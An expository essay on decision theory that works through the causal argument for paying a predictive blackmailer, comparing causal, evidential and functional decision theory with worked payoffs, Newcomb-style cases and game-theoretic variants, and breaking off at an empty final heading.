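# The causal argument for paying a blackmailer, and its use against functional decision theory

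## The blackmail case and three ways to judge a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. Much of it deals with choices that nobody else is trying to predict, such as whether to carry an umbrella when it might rain. A more disputed part deals with choices that somebody else has already tried to predict and has acted on. Whether to pay a blackmailer can be such a choice. A blackmailer who is good at predicting people does not threaten anyone she expects to refuse, so most of the people she threatens are people who pay. But once a threat has arrived, refusing cannot undo it and may leave the target much worse off than paying would. Philosophers disagree about what the target should do then.

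The best-known argument for refusing to pay a blackmailer is in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the paper for a journal, thought its advice on blackmail was plainly wrong and explained why on his blog in 2018.

### Donald and Stormy

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* opens with an example in which Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out and is thinking of demanding hush money. If she makes the demand and Donald refuses and exposes her, both of them suffer, because the public learns what he did and that she is a blackmailer. If he pays, he loses money but keeps his secret. So once she has made the demand, Donald does better by paying. Stormy can work this out too, so the demand is worth making.

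If Donald would instead respond to blackmail by making everything public, even at great cost to himself, and Stormy knows this, she has nothing to gain from threatening him and a good deal to lose. She therefore keeps quiet, and Donald keeps both his money and his secret. Schwarz presents the case as an example of the standard lore that being irrational can be advantageous. Vic objected in the comments that Donald only needs to be *thought* irrational. Schwarz agreed that the reputation helps, but held that there is also a sense in which Donald would be better off really being that sort of man, and always having been. The better Stormy is at predicting what people would do, the more closely Donald's reputation with her must match what he is really like.

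The story leaves Donald several ordinary reasons to refuse. Blackmailers come back for more, and other people learn who pays. Nobody disputes that these reasons count, and a case that includes them cannot be used to distinguish the rival theories. Schwarz removes them in a simpler version, in which a single payment of $1 saves the target from ruin. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting the target's reaction. The target is certain that he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing is useless as a signal to later blackmailers.

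The case used below keeps both of these stipulations and adds two more. The blackmailer makes her threat if she predicts that the target will pay and otherwise does nothing, and nobody else ever learns what the target did. The target knows all of this, and he also knows that the secret will come out if he refuses. In Schwarz's story, Donald's own refusal reveals the secret. Yudkowsky and Soares instead use a computer program that will publish the secret unless the money arrives within 24 hours, and the blackmailer cannot stop the program once it is running.

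The argument depends on the blackmailer being "not infallible". An infallible blackmailer never threatens anyone who would refuse, so nobody ever receives a threat and refuses it, and anyone who received one could deduce that he was going to pay. In January 2019, a reader commented under Schwarz's post that if the follower of a theory can never end up with the bad outcome, that outcome is no evidence against the theory. Schwarz replied that he had meant all his cases to involve predictors who can err. With even a small rate of error, a few people who would refuse do get threats. We can then reasonably ask what they should do, and a theory that recommends refusing can be judged by the result.

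A target who receives no threat gets 0, one who receives a threat and pays gets −1, and one who receives a threat and refuses gets −9. These numbers are utilities, so they measure how much the target minds each outcome, all things considered. If paying would wound his pride, the −1 already includes that. The gap between paying and refusing is narrower than in the published versions of the case (Yudkowsky and Soares set a payment of $1,000 against damages of $1,000,000), but the smaller numbers make the arithmetic easier and don't change the structure of the case.

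| 1. Prediction | 2. Threat | 3. Choice | 4. Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blackmailer forecasts whether her target would pay. | If she forecasts payment, she threatens him. If she forecasts refusal, she does nothing. | A target with a threat in hand pays or refuses. | No threat: 0. Threat and payment: −1. Threat and refusal: −9. |

By the time the target chooses, the prediction and the threat have already been made. The three theories differ on whether he may still take them into account.

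### Expected utility

All three theories start from the same idea. An act may turn out in various ways depending on the state of the world, and the act's expected utility is the average value of those results, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over the possible states S, and U(A and S) is the utility of doing A in state S. The agent should pick the act with the highest total.

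Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the words "if A" matter with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying would spoil her fun for nothing whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as settled whatever she does. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Let a pass be worth 1 with study and 5 without, and a failure −8 with study and −2 without. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

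In the student's case, everyone agrees on the probability of a pass "if she studies". They disagree when an act is correlated with a state it does not cause. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) writes the three theories as a single sum in which only this probability differs, and this section uses the same layout.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability:

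EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

P(S | A) is the probability of S given that you do A. The act counts as news, and you should choose the act you would most like to learn you had chosen.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses a causal probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S ∖ A) × U(A and S)

P(S ∖ A) is the probability that S would come about if you did A, with everything your act cannot influence held fixed. Paul Weirich's entry *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that shows how this differs from the evidential reading. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it does not cause it to. EDT gives weight to such merely evidential links between an act and a state, while CDT ignores them on the ground that a good decision aims at good results, not signs of them.

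Functional decision theory (FDT), the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, uses a third probability, for which MacAskill introduced the dagger:

EU(A) = Σ P(S † A) × U(A and S)

P(S † A) is the probability that S would hold if your decision procedure output A in this situation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two accurate calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, because they compute the same function, though neither influences the other. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and if someone had bought a green one instead, the other would still be pink. On this view, a person who predicts you by modelling how you think is like the second calculator. Her prediction and your act both depend on what your procedure outputs, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. FDT therefore takes account of more than CDT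 does, because it includes such predictions, and less than EDT does, because it ignores mere coincidence. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later statement of the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) likewise have the agent ask which output of her decision function, rather than which physical act, would give the best outcome.

The definition is awkward because it involves supposing something impossible. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfying account of how to reason from one, and they consider this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. In simple cases, their intent is clear enough. When you imagine deciding differently, you also imagine that a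 good predictor foresaw that decision.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for separating these theories is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You stand before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

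For a follower of EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000. The expected utility of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. A follower of FDT gets the same two figures by asking what the predictor would have foreseen if her decision procedure had given the other answer. Followers of both theories therefore take one box. A follower of CDT reasons that the money is already there or it isn't, and her choice can't change that. Whatever the chance that the box is full, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, so she takes both.

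Many causal decision theorists think that making the predictor perfect would not change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise holds that even someone who was certain to find the million by taking one box would still have done better by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this requires the agent to imagine that a predictor who never errs makes an error just when the agent chooses.

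So far EDT and FDT agree. They disagree if the opaque box is made transparent and the predictor fills it only if she foresees that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Suppose you do see the million. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* points out that a follower of EDT now takes both boxes. She already knows what they hold, so her choice gives her no further evidence about their contents, and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. A follower of FDT still takes only the box with the million.

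The three theories differ in how the agent uses what she sees. Under EDT and CDT, once she sees the money, she assigns probability 1 to the box being full, whichever act she considers. Under FDT, she uses the sight of the money to identify which question her procedure is answering, namely what to do on seeing a full box. She then compares the possible answers by how things would go under each, including how likely she would have been to see a full box in the first place.

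### The verdicts on blackmail

Blackmail has the same form as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, because the target can see the threat much as the agent there can see the million. Under CDT the threat is a fixed fact that neither act can alter, so paying is worth −1 and refusing −9. Under EDT the values are the same. Before any threat arrived, learning that he was a refuser would have been good news for the target, because it would have made a threat unlikely. Once he has received the threat, the same news would mean only that he is about to lose 9 instead of 1. Followers of both theories therefore pay, even though, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe of their own blackmail case, either would gladly have spent something beforehand to bind himself to refuse.

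Under FDT, the expected payoff of each choice depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. Suppose she predicts correctly 99% of the time, whether the target would pay or refuse. If the target's decision procedure is to pay when threatened, she threatens him with probability 0.99, and his expected payoff is −0.99. If the procedure is to refuse, she threatens him only when she mispredicts, with probability 0.01, and his expected payoff is 0.01 × (−9) = −0.09.

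| | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice after the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | −1 | −9 | Pay |
| EDT | −1 | −9 | Pay |
| FDT, with a predictor 99% accurate | −0.99 | −0.09 | Refuse |

The follower of FDT refuses even while holding the letter, when he knows that the blackmailer predicted him wrongly and that refusing will lose him 9. At these payoffs, he would pay like the others if the blackmailer's accuracy were below 90%. Schwarz accepted this in an exchange with a reader in October 2022. His objection needs only that some blackmailer be accurate enough for FDT to forbid paying her even $1, which he finds insane advice. He concedes that calling it insane is not much of an argument, since neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict from premises the other side would accept.

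## The causal argument for paying, premise by premise

The verdict that Schwarz gives on blackmail follows from a short argument built on the principles of CDT. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Whether a choice is rational depends on how it compares with the other options open to the agent at the time.
2. The agent should compare those options by what each would causally bring about.
3. The blackmailer has already made her threat, and none of the target's options affects whether she made it.
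4. Given the threat, paying has better consequences than refusing.
5. So the rational choice is to pay.

Anyone who accepts the first four statements has to accept the fifth, so an opponent must reject at least one of them.

Premise 4 follows from the payoffs. A threatened target gets −1 by paying and −9 by refusing, so paying is better by 8, whatever the blackmailer's accuracy. Paying is also better if the target has not yet seen the threat. Suppose the blackmailer has already decided whether to send a demand, and the target has an unopened letter that may be her demand or a gas bill. He gives probability p to its being a demand and decides, before opening it, whether he will pay if it is. Under CDT, p stays fixed while he compares his options. Deciding to pay is worth −1 × p and deciding to refuse is worth −9 × p, so paying is better by 8p. If he then opens the letter and finds the demand,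 p becomes 1 and the difference becomes 8.

The essay *Can you control the past?* does the same calculation for Newcomb's problem. If the opaque box has a 1% chance of being full, taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

Accuracy does affect who receives a demand. The table below gives an example in which the blackmailer assesses 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse.

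| Blackmailer's accuracy | Payers who get a demand | Refusers who get a demand | What each recipient gains by paying instead of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 400 | 8 |
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 8 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 | 8 |

A very accurate blackmailer sends few demands to refusers, so followers of FDT want to be refusers. But the 10 refusers who do receive a demand from her would each gain 8 by paying, the same as each of the 400 who receive one from a poor predictor. Under CDT, her accuracy affects how likely a target is to receive the letter, but not what he should do once he has it.

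### The options still open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a decision problem as starting from a set of options. The target has two, paying and refusing. He would most like never to have received the threat, but he can't choose that.

Schwarz makes the point with his $1 version of the case. FDT forbids even this payment, on the ground that someone who would refuse would probably not have received the demand. Schwarz asks how that is even relevant, since the target has received it and not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". In the running payoffs, people who would refuse mostly get 0, which is better than −1, but someone who has already received the demand gets −9 by refusing.

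In a May 2020 comment, Schwarz stated the general principle behind this, that how someone came to face a choice usually has no bearing on what they ought to choose. A reader had sent him a defence of FDT according to which an outcome can depend on what someone would do in a situation that never arises. Schwarz replied that he saw what was probably meant, but didn't think it was relevant to rational choice and had found no argument that it was.

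History can still matter under CDT as evidence about the future. If this blackmailer had taken money from earlier victims and published their secrets anyway, the target would have a reason not to pay, because paying might not protect him. CDT excludes only reasons that concern how the target came to be threatened and have no bearing on what happens next.

CDT treats the threat like a sunk cost, which is a cost that no available choice can recover. Someone who finds a play dull at the interval should not stay just because her ticket was expensive, since the money is gone whether she stays or leaves. Likewise, the threat has been made whether the target pays or refuses. But the comparison is misleading as an objection to FDT. The theatre did not set the ticket price by predicting whether the playgoer would stay to the end, whereas the blackmailer made her threat because she had predicted the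 target's choice. Defenders of FDT think this connection makes the threat relevant, and calling the threat a sunk cost assumes that they are wrong.

In an example Schwarz developed from another reader's comment, a past event does depend on a prediction in this way. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back, though she can't make him return it. She convinces him that before giving him the money, she worked out what FDT would recommend if she later asked for $9. She found that it would recommend returning it, and this amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Under FDT, Fred should return the $9 and end up with $11, because if FDT recommended keeping the money, he would probably have received only $10. Under CDT, he already has $20 and should keep all of it. The reader chose small sums because they suspected that the million dollars in Newcomb's problem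 makes taking both boxes look greedy, and so makes taking one box sound right.

### Why only influence counts

The early causal decision theorists defended premise 2 mainly against EDT. David Lewis opened *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) by accusing the evidential theory of commending an irrational policy of "managing the news" about matters the agent has no control over. People who see a therapist, for example, are more likely to be anxious than people who don't, but nobody becomes calmer by cancelling an appointment. Someone who cancelled for that reason would have less evidence that she was anxious and would be just as anxious as before. (Schwarz notes that defenders of EDT, such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, have argued that a case in which their theory really gave such advice would have to be highly unusual.)

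The same reasoning applies when the correlation is with another person's choice. Joyce (2016) describes a standard argument about a prisoner who can inform on an accomplice called Twin. The prisoner's choice won't affect Twin's, and whatever Twin does, the prisoner will spend less time in jail by informing. In Schwarz's version, the accomplice is a clone. Confessing reduces the prisoner's sentence from ten years to five if the clone confesses, and from one year to none if the clone stays silent. The two will very probably choose alike, and they would serve only a year each if both stayed silent. But neither prisoner's silence would cause the other's, so under CDT both should confess.

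Several philosophers put this idea into formulas at about the same time. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, goes through their texts and argues that all of them, in one way or another, have the agent ask what would happen if she chose each option. The simplest formula is the one that Robert Stalnaker and, in 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed:

EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

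Here O is a possible outcome, V(O) is its value, and A □→ O is the statement "if I were to do A, O would happen". The agent weights each outcome's value by how confident she is in that statement. Joyce likewise held in his 1999 book on the subject that evaluating an act means asking "what would happen were it to be done".

The phrase "causally bring about" in premise 2 is loose. Gallow distinguishes causing an event from having influence over whether it happens. Suppose you want a window broken and someone else's rock is already on its way to it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, and you could rightly be blamed for it, but you have no control over whether the window breaks, because it breaks either way. CDT is concerned with control. In the blackmail case, the target controls whether the secret comes out,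 because it comes out if he refuses and stays hidden if he pays. Someone might object that if he refuses, the blackmailer and not he will have ruined him. That may well be right about who deserves the blame, but it doesn't change what the target controls.

Premise 2 also cannot mean that only the effects of an act count. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz considers Frank, who cares about speaking the truth for its own sake. Whether a statement is true is not an effect of making it, so a theory that counted only effects would wrongly make Frank's concern irrelevant to what he should say. A blackmail target may similarly dislike the act of paying as well as its effects, and the −1 already includes that dislike.

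Lewis's complaint about managing the news does not fit followers of FDT very well. A target who refuses after receiving the demand gets no good news by refusing, and followers of EDT, at whom Lewis aimed the complaint, pay in this case. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Lewis that a mere correlation gives no reason to act, but they hold that the subjunctive dependence between a choice and a prediction of it is more than a correlation. A causal decision theorist will answer, correctly, that this connection still gives the target no influence over whether he receives a threat. But examples like the therapist's do not show that influence is the only connection that should matter, because nobody in them models anyone's reasoning.

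### How the founders hold the past fixed

Nobody in this debate thinks that refusing would retroactively stop the blackmailer from writing. Premise 3 becomes controversial when the target imagines refusing and uses the premise to decide whether to imagine that the threat is still there.

Ordinary English allows both suppositions. In Gallow's example, someone took both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. We can say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have got $1 million. We can also say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected her to take two, and she would have got nothing. The first reading is called backtracking, because it reasons from a different choice to a different past. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except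 the choice and whatever the choice influences.

Lewis built this into his formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is what he called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. P(K) is not conditional on the act A, so it stays the same whichever act the agent considers. For the target with the unopened letter, there are two such hypotheses. In the first, the letter is a demand, and paying gives −1 while refusing gives −9. In the second, the letter is not a demand, and he gets 0 whatever he decides. The p in the earlier calculation is the probability of the first hypothesis, and considering a refusal does not lower it.

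*Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether it is plausible that the English "if" holds the past fixed in this way. Someone known to be obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep can truly say that if he had got up at 6 instead of 8, he would have gone to bed at 10 instead of midnight. The paper does not press the objection, because Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditional holds the past fixed. The stipulation makes premise 3 safe, but premise 2 then needs more support. Theorists can also define a conditional that does not hold the past fixed, so they have to explain why an agent should be guided by the one that does.

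Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that followers of Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT in terms of such conditionals. If they stop, they can still make the blackmail argument. As Gallow points out, Lewis stated his theory so that people with different analyses of causal influence could all accept it, and on any reasonable analysis the target has no influence over a letter that has already arrived.

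Backtracking is also harder to make sense of in the blackmail case than in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a person who imagines taking one box and finding the million still takes one box in the imagined scenario. But if a blackmailer's target imagines that he refuses, and that the blackmailer therefore foresaw this and never wrote, the scenario no longer contains a demand for him to refuse. In his referee report, Schwarz objected that FDT, read as a theory about what would happen if the agent refused, would judge refusal by scenarios in which no one refuses. He advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop such claims and speak only of what would be the case if FDT recommended refusing.

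Determinism raises a further difficulty. If the laws of nature and the past together fix every choice, then a different choice would require either different laws or a different past. Lewis held that the laws would be different and the past the same, while Cian Dorr holds the reverse. Schwarz shows that each view leads to odd advice for someone whose life's work depends on whatever would be different. On Lewis's view, a man who has spent his life defending the true laws of nature should not give $1,000 to charity if he is fairly sure that he won't, because if he did, the laws would be different and he would have devoted his life to a mistake. Gallow rejects both views, taking a causal conditional to hold fixed everything the agent does not influence, including the laws and the distant past. The blackmail target cares about his secret and his money and has no such stake in the laws of physics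 or the exact state of the early universe, so this dispute gives him no reason to refuse.

### Where the opponents disagree

Defenders of FDT reject premise 2 because they compare the possible outputs of a decision procedure rather than the effects of an act. They can accept premise 3 as worded, since they agree that the threat is in the past and that the target's choice has no causal effect on it. But they deny that this justifies holding the threat fixed while comparing the options, as CDT does.

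Followers of EDT also reject premise 2 but still pay. So one can reach the conclusion without the premise that makes the argument causal. Another way to reach it is through MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff.

Defenders of resolute choice reject premise 1. They hold that it can be rational to carry out a plan because it was rational to adopt it. They can agree with the causal decision theorist about the consequences of paying and refusing now, because they do not think that comparing those consequences settles whether it is rational to pay.

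Premise 4 is the one that most people would question in real life, but the stipulations of the case protect it.

### Implying a verdict and refuting a rival

The argument shows that anyone who accepts CDT should pay in this case. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and they count it against CDT. To refute FDT, the argument would need premises that FDT's defenders accept or that the critic can support independently, but premise 2 is nearly a statement of CDT itself. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Some other critics call it an obvious truth that giving in is rational once the threat has arrived, while granting that one would want to be the kind of agent who never gives in.

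If the verdict really is obvious, a critic doesn't need the five steps. She can reject FDT by using the case as a counterexample, in which the theory gives advice that anyone can see is wrong. CDT and EDT agree that one should pay the $1, so this intuition doesn't depend on taking a side in their dispute over Newcomb's problem. A critic who used Newcomb's problem instead would be relying on an intuition that many of her colleagues don't share. Lewis himself acknowledged that many philosophers who understand Newcomb problems very well disagree with him about them.

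But the $1 version may get some of its force from the size of the demand. The reader who wrote to Schwarz in October 2022 suggested that if a blackmailer threatens $100,000 of harm, one should probably pay a demand of $1 and probably refuse a demand of $99,000. The causal argument applies equally to both, since paying $99,000 to avoid a loss of $100,000 still leaves the target $1,000 better off. Someone who is sure about paying the $1 but hesitates over the $99,000 is therefore responding to more than the causal argument. A causal decision theorist could reply that the hesitation comes from real life, where a person who hands over $99,000 can expect another demand. If so, ordinary habits of thought are affecting our judgments about these cases despite the stipulations, and they could be affecting the judgment about the $1 too.

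CDT also faces counterexamples. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Whether P is true or false, Bet 1 is better by $9. But P concerns the causes of Suzie's choice, in such a way that she is certain to lose if she takes Bet 1 and certain to win if she takes Bet 2. CDT evaluates an act only by its effects, not its causes, so it recommends Bet 1. The paper concludes that this advice is plainly wrong and that CDT "stands refuted". Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he finds problematic. If a defender of CDT may accept a surprising verdict because the theory behind it is sound, a defender of FDT may do the same over the $1.

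Schwarz does have a reason to favour CDT that does not depend on verdicts about cases. Representation theorems derive the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on rational preference. Joyce's 1999 book contains one for CDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, partly because of blackmail. As he reads it, Joyce's theorem requires that when an agent supposes an act, she performs that act in the supposed situation. But if the target supposes that FDT recommends refusing, he supposes a situation in which he probably receives no threat and so refuses nothing. If Schwarz is right, defenders of FDT would have to find their own theorem or explain which of Joyce's conditions a rational agent may violate. The lack of a theorem would make FDT less well supported than CDT, but it would not prove that the target should pay.

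## When causal decision theory itself says to refuse

CDT recommends paying in the case used so far because, under its stipulations, the only important effect of paying is that the secret stays hidden. If a stipulation changes, the recommendation can change too. Causal decision theorists already accept several familiar reasons for refusing blackmailers.

### Later demands

Suppose other people will hear what the target did. If he pays, he will face n more demands, each costing him 1, and if he refuses, nobody will threaten him again. Paying is then worth −1 − n, while refusing is still worth −9. The two are equal when n is 8, so a follower of CDT refuses if refusing would prevent more than eight later demands.

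If refusing would prevent only half of the later demands, there would have to be more than 16 of them for refusing to be better. Fewer are enough if the demands grow. Two later demands of 5 each, both of which refusing would prevent, would bring the total loss from paying to 11, compared with 9 from refusing. But when the threatened harm is very large compared with the payment, reputation alone seldom justifies refusing. With a payment of $1,000 and damages of $1,000,000, refusing would have to prevent more than 999 further demands of the same size.

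In a forum discussion called *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, one commenter imagines a man demanding $1,000 not to blow up a car. The owner replies that last month he let someone slash his tyres rather than hand over $20, and invites the man to check the police records. The man leaves to look for an easier victim. The earlier refusal helped cause the man to give up, so a follower of CDT would count that benefit when deciding whether to pay the $20.

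### Pride and spite

A target whom nobody will ever threaten again may still refuse under CDT if he cares enough about not giving in. Suppose the payoffs of −1 and −9 cover only his money and his secret, and defying the blackmailer is worth a further k to him. Refusing is then worth −9 + k, which is better than −1 if k is more than 8. The same holds if he gets no satisfaction from defiance but hates submitting enough to lower the value of paying by more than 8.

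Schwarz proposes preferences of this kind as an alternative to FDT. If Donald would rather take Stormy down with him than submit to her, CDT recommends refusing, and if Stormy knows this, she leaves him alone. Concern for others can similarly lead CDT to recommend silence in the case of the prisoner and her clone. If she minds the clone's years in jail as much as her own, she should minimize their total. The total is ten years if the clone confesses, whatever she does, but if the clone stays silent, it is two years if she is silent too and ten if she confesses. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so she stays silent, and this reasoning doesn't depend on what her choice indicates about the clone's.

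The pride needed to refuse blackmail can be enormous. In Schwarz's $1 version, the target would have to value defiance almost as much as escaping ruin. Pride is also cruder than FDT because it doesn't depend on how well the blackmailer predicts. Against a blackmailer who is right 60% of the time, a target who always refuses is threatened 40% of the time and loses 3.6 on average in money and exposure. A target who always pays loses 0.6 on average, so a follower of FDT with ordinary preferences would pay this blackmailer, but a man whose pride is worth more than 8 would refuse her.

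In answering an argument for refusing, Schwarz considers how evolution might have shaped our response to blackmail. Similar situations have probably come up often in our history, and people who refused may have done better, so one might expect natural selection to have produced people who make the supposedly irrational choice. Schwarz replies that selection could have given people different preferences instead. He refers readers to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and a chapter of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* traces a related idea to the economist Robert Frank, who suggested that moral feelings evolved because they commit us to behaviour that would otherwise be irrational.

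Skyrms's models explain how such behaviour could spread. He told Marshall in an interview that irrational behaviour can persist or even take over when members of a population do not meet at random. A blackmailer who can recognise refusers makes the meetings non-random, because she threatens other people instead. If the payoffs in the running example measured reproductive success, refusers would do better than payers only where blackmailers predicted people's responses with more than 90% accuracy. Against blackmailers who could not tell the two apart, refusers would receive as many threats as payers and lose nine times as much from each.

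There is little historical evidence that refusing one-off demands was beneficial. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) point out in *Models and Reality*, a review of Skyrms's book, that early humans lived in small bands and so almost never had one-off dealings with one another. If so, refusing may have benefited them simply because they would deal with the same people again. A temper formed under those conditions could still make someone refuse a one-off demand today, but that would not show that one-off refusals were ever beneficial.

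Barrett and colleagues also suggest that people who cooperate in one-off prisoner's dilemmas may be reasoning that the other player is just like them and will do whatever they do, rather than acting on unusual preferences. The reviewers treat this reasoning as confusing correlation with cause. A defender of FDT would say it is close to right when the other player really does reason in the same way. So we can't tell from people's cooperation, or their refusal of blackmail, alone whether they have the preferences Schwarz describes or are reasoning in a way that CDT forbids.

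An obvious objection to Schwarz's proposal is that it changes what the agent wants and leaves the original question unanswered. The objection is correct about the original case. Once defiance is worth more than 8, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all refuse a blackmailer who predicts better than chance, so the case no longer distinguishes the theories. Barrett and colleagues make the corresponding point about the prisoner's dilemma. Utilities are part of what defines a game, so people who care about each other enough to make cooperation rational are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

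Schwarz can accept all this, because he offers the proposal as a reply to the argument from evolution. If causal agents with some pride also escape blackmail, then the success of people who refuse is no evidence that FDT is correct. The reply doesn't help a target with ordinary preferences who has just received a demand. He can't make himself proud enough in time, and even if he could, he would have no reason under CDT to do so, since by his present values he would be giving up 8.

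### Threats the blackmailer would rather not carry out

So far, refusing has meant certain exposure. But if the blackmailer has to expose the target herself, she can decide whether to do so after he refuses, and exposing him may harm her too. She might be arrested or become known as a blackmailer. Suppose a payment is worth 1 to her and exposing him leaves her 2 worse off.

| Target's choice | Blackmailer's response | Target gets | Blackmailer gets |
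|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Stay quiet | −1 | 1 |
| Refuse | Stay quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Expose him | −9 | −2 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, working out the last choice first and then what the earlier player would do if he foresaw it. After a refusal, the blackmailer can stay quiet and get 0 or expose the target and get −2. If this is a one-off and she cares only about these payoffs, she stays quiet. The target foresees this, so he expects 0 from refusing and −1 from paying, and he refuses. The blackmailer can foresee his refusal, so she has no reason to make the threat.

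Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same result in a more general model, where the threatener cannot commit to carrying out the threat or to holding back once paid. If carrying it out would leave her worse off, she cannot extract any money.

They also consider a threatener who would gain by carrying out her threat, perhaps because a newspaper would buy the secret. The victim can then believe her threat, but not a promise to stay silent. If the game has a known last period, she will expose him in that period, whatever he has paid, so he pays nothing and she carries out the threat. If the game can go on indefinitely, he may keep paying, and she stays quiet to get the next payment.

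Both results fit the rule that, under CDT, the target should pay only if paying would reduce the risk of exposure by more than about 11 percentage points. Let q be the probability that the secret comes out if he refuses, and r the probability that it comes out if he pays. Paying is worth −1 − 9r and refusing is worth −9q, so paying is better only if q − r is more than 1/9. The difference can be too small if exposure would hurt the blackmailer, because q may then be close to 0, or if exposure would benefit her, because r may then be close to 1.

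This explains why, in the standard cases, exposure is automatic or does the blackmailer little harm, and also depends on whether the target pays. Skyrms (2008), in *Commitment*, describes an automatic threat from the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will destroy all human life if an enemy attacks. The machine also goes off if anyone tampers with it, so its builders can't disable it after an attack. If they could, they would want to, and an enemy who expected them to do so would not be deterred. The unstoppable computer program in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case has the same purpose, because the target gains nothing by working out that the blackmailer would like to stop it.

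The spiteful temperament that protects a target from blackmail can also help a blackmailer, because it makes her threat believable. If exposing a man who refused her would give her pleasure worth more than the 2 it costs her, she will do it, and a follower of CDT who knows this pays. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a similar example in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver known to be mad enough never to swerve wins against a rational opponent.

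The backward induction above assumes that the blackmailer chooses afresh after each refusal. In the comments on *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, one side of an exchange argues that blackmail differs from Chicken because the players move in turn, so a threat isn't credible if carrying it out would hurt the blackmailer. The other side replies that the order of moves doesn't matter if both players follow updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT in which an agent chooses a whole policy using the beliefs she held before observing anything. A blackmailer who follows UDT might adopt a policy of exposing anyone who refuses, and keep to it even when exposing them leaves him worse off. The target can therefore dismiss such a threat only if he is fairly sure that his blackmailer doesn't reason this way.

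The argument from reputation also fails, by backward induction, if the players are perfectly rational and know which demand will be the last. Suppose everyone knows that the target will face exactly ten demands, each backed by an effective threat. At the tenth he has nobody left to deter, so under CDT he pays. The tenth blackmailer can predict this whatever he did earlier, so refusing the ninth demand would not deter her, and he pays that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier demand, so he pays from the first and never builds a reputation for refusing.

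Schwarz's textbook gives a reason to distrust long chains of this kind. Two players take turns to end a game or continue it, and the pot grows by £2 with each turn. By backward induction, the first player should stop at once with £2, though both could end up with about £100. But if she continues, she has done something the induction ruled out, so the second player can't be sure that she will follow it later. Similarly, a blackmailer whose victim refuses the first of ten demands has evidence that the victim may refuse the next.

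The doubt can also hurt the target. If he receives a threat that a rational blackmailer would have had no reason to make, he should wonder whether she is rational. Under CDT, he should then pay even if she is unlikely to carry out the threat. Any chance above one in nine is enough if paying would certainly keep her quiet.

### XOR Blackmail

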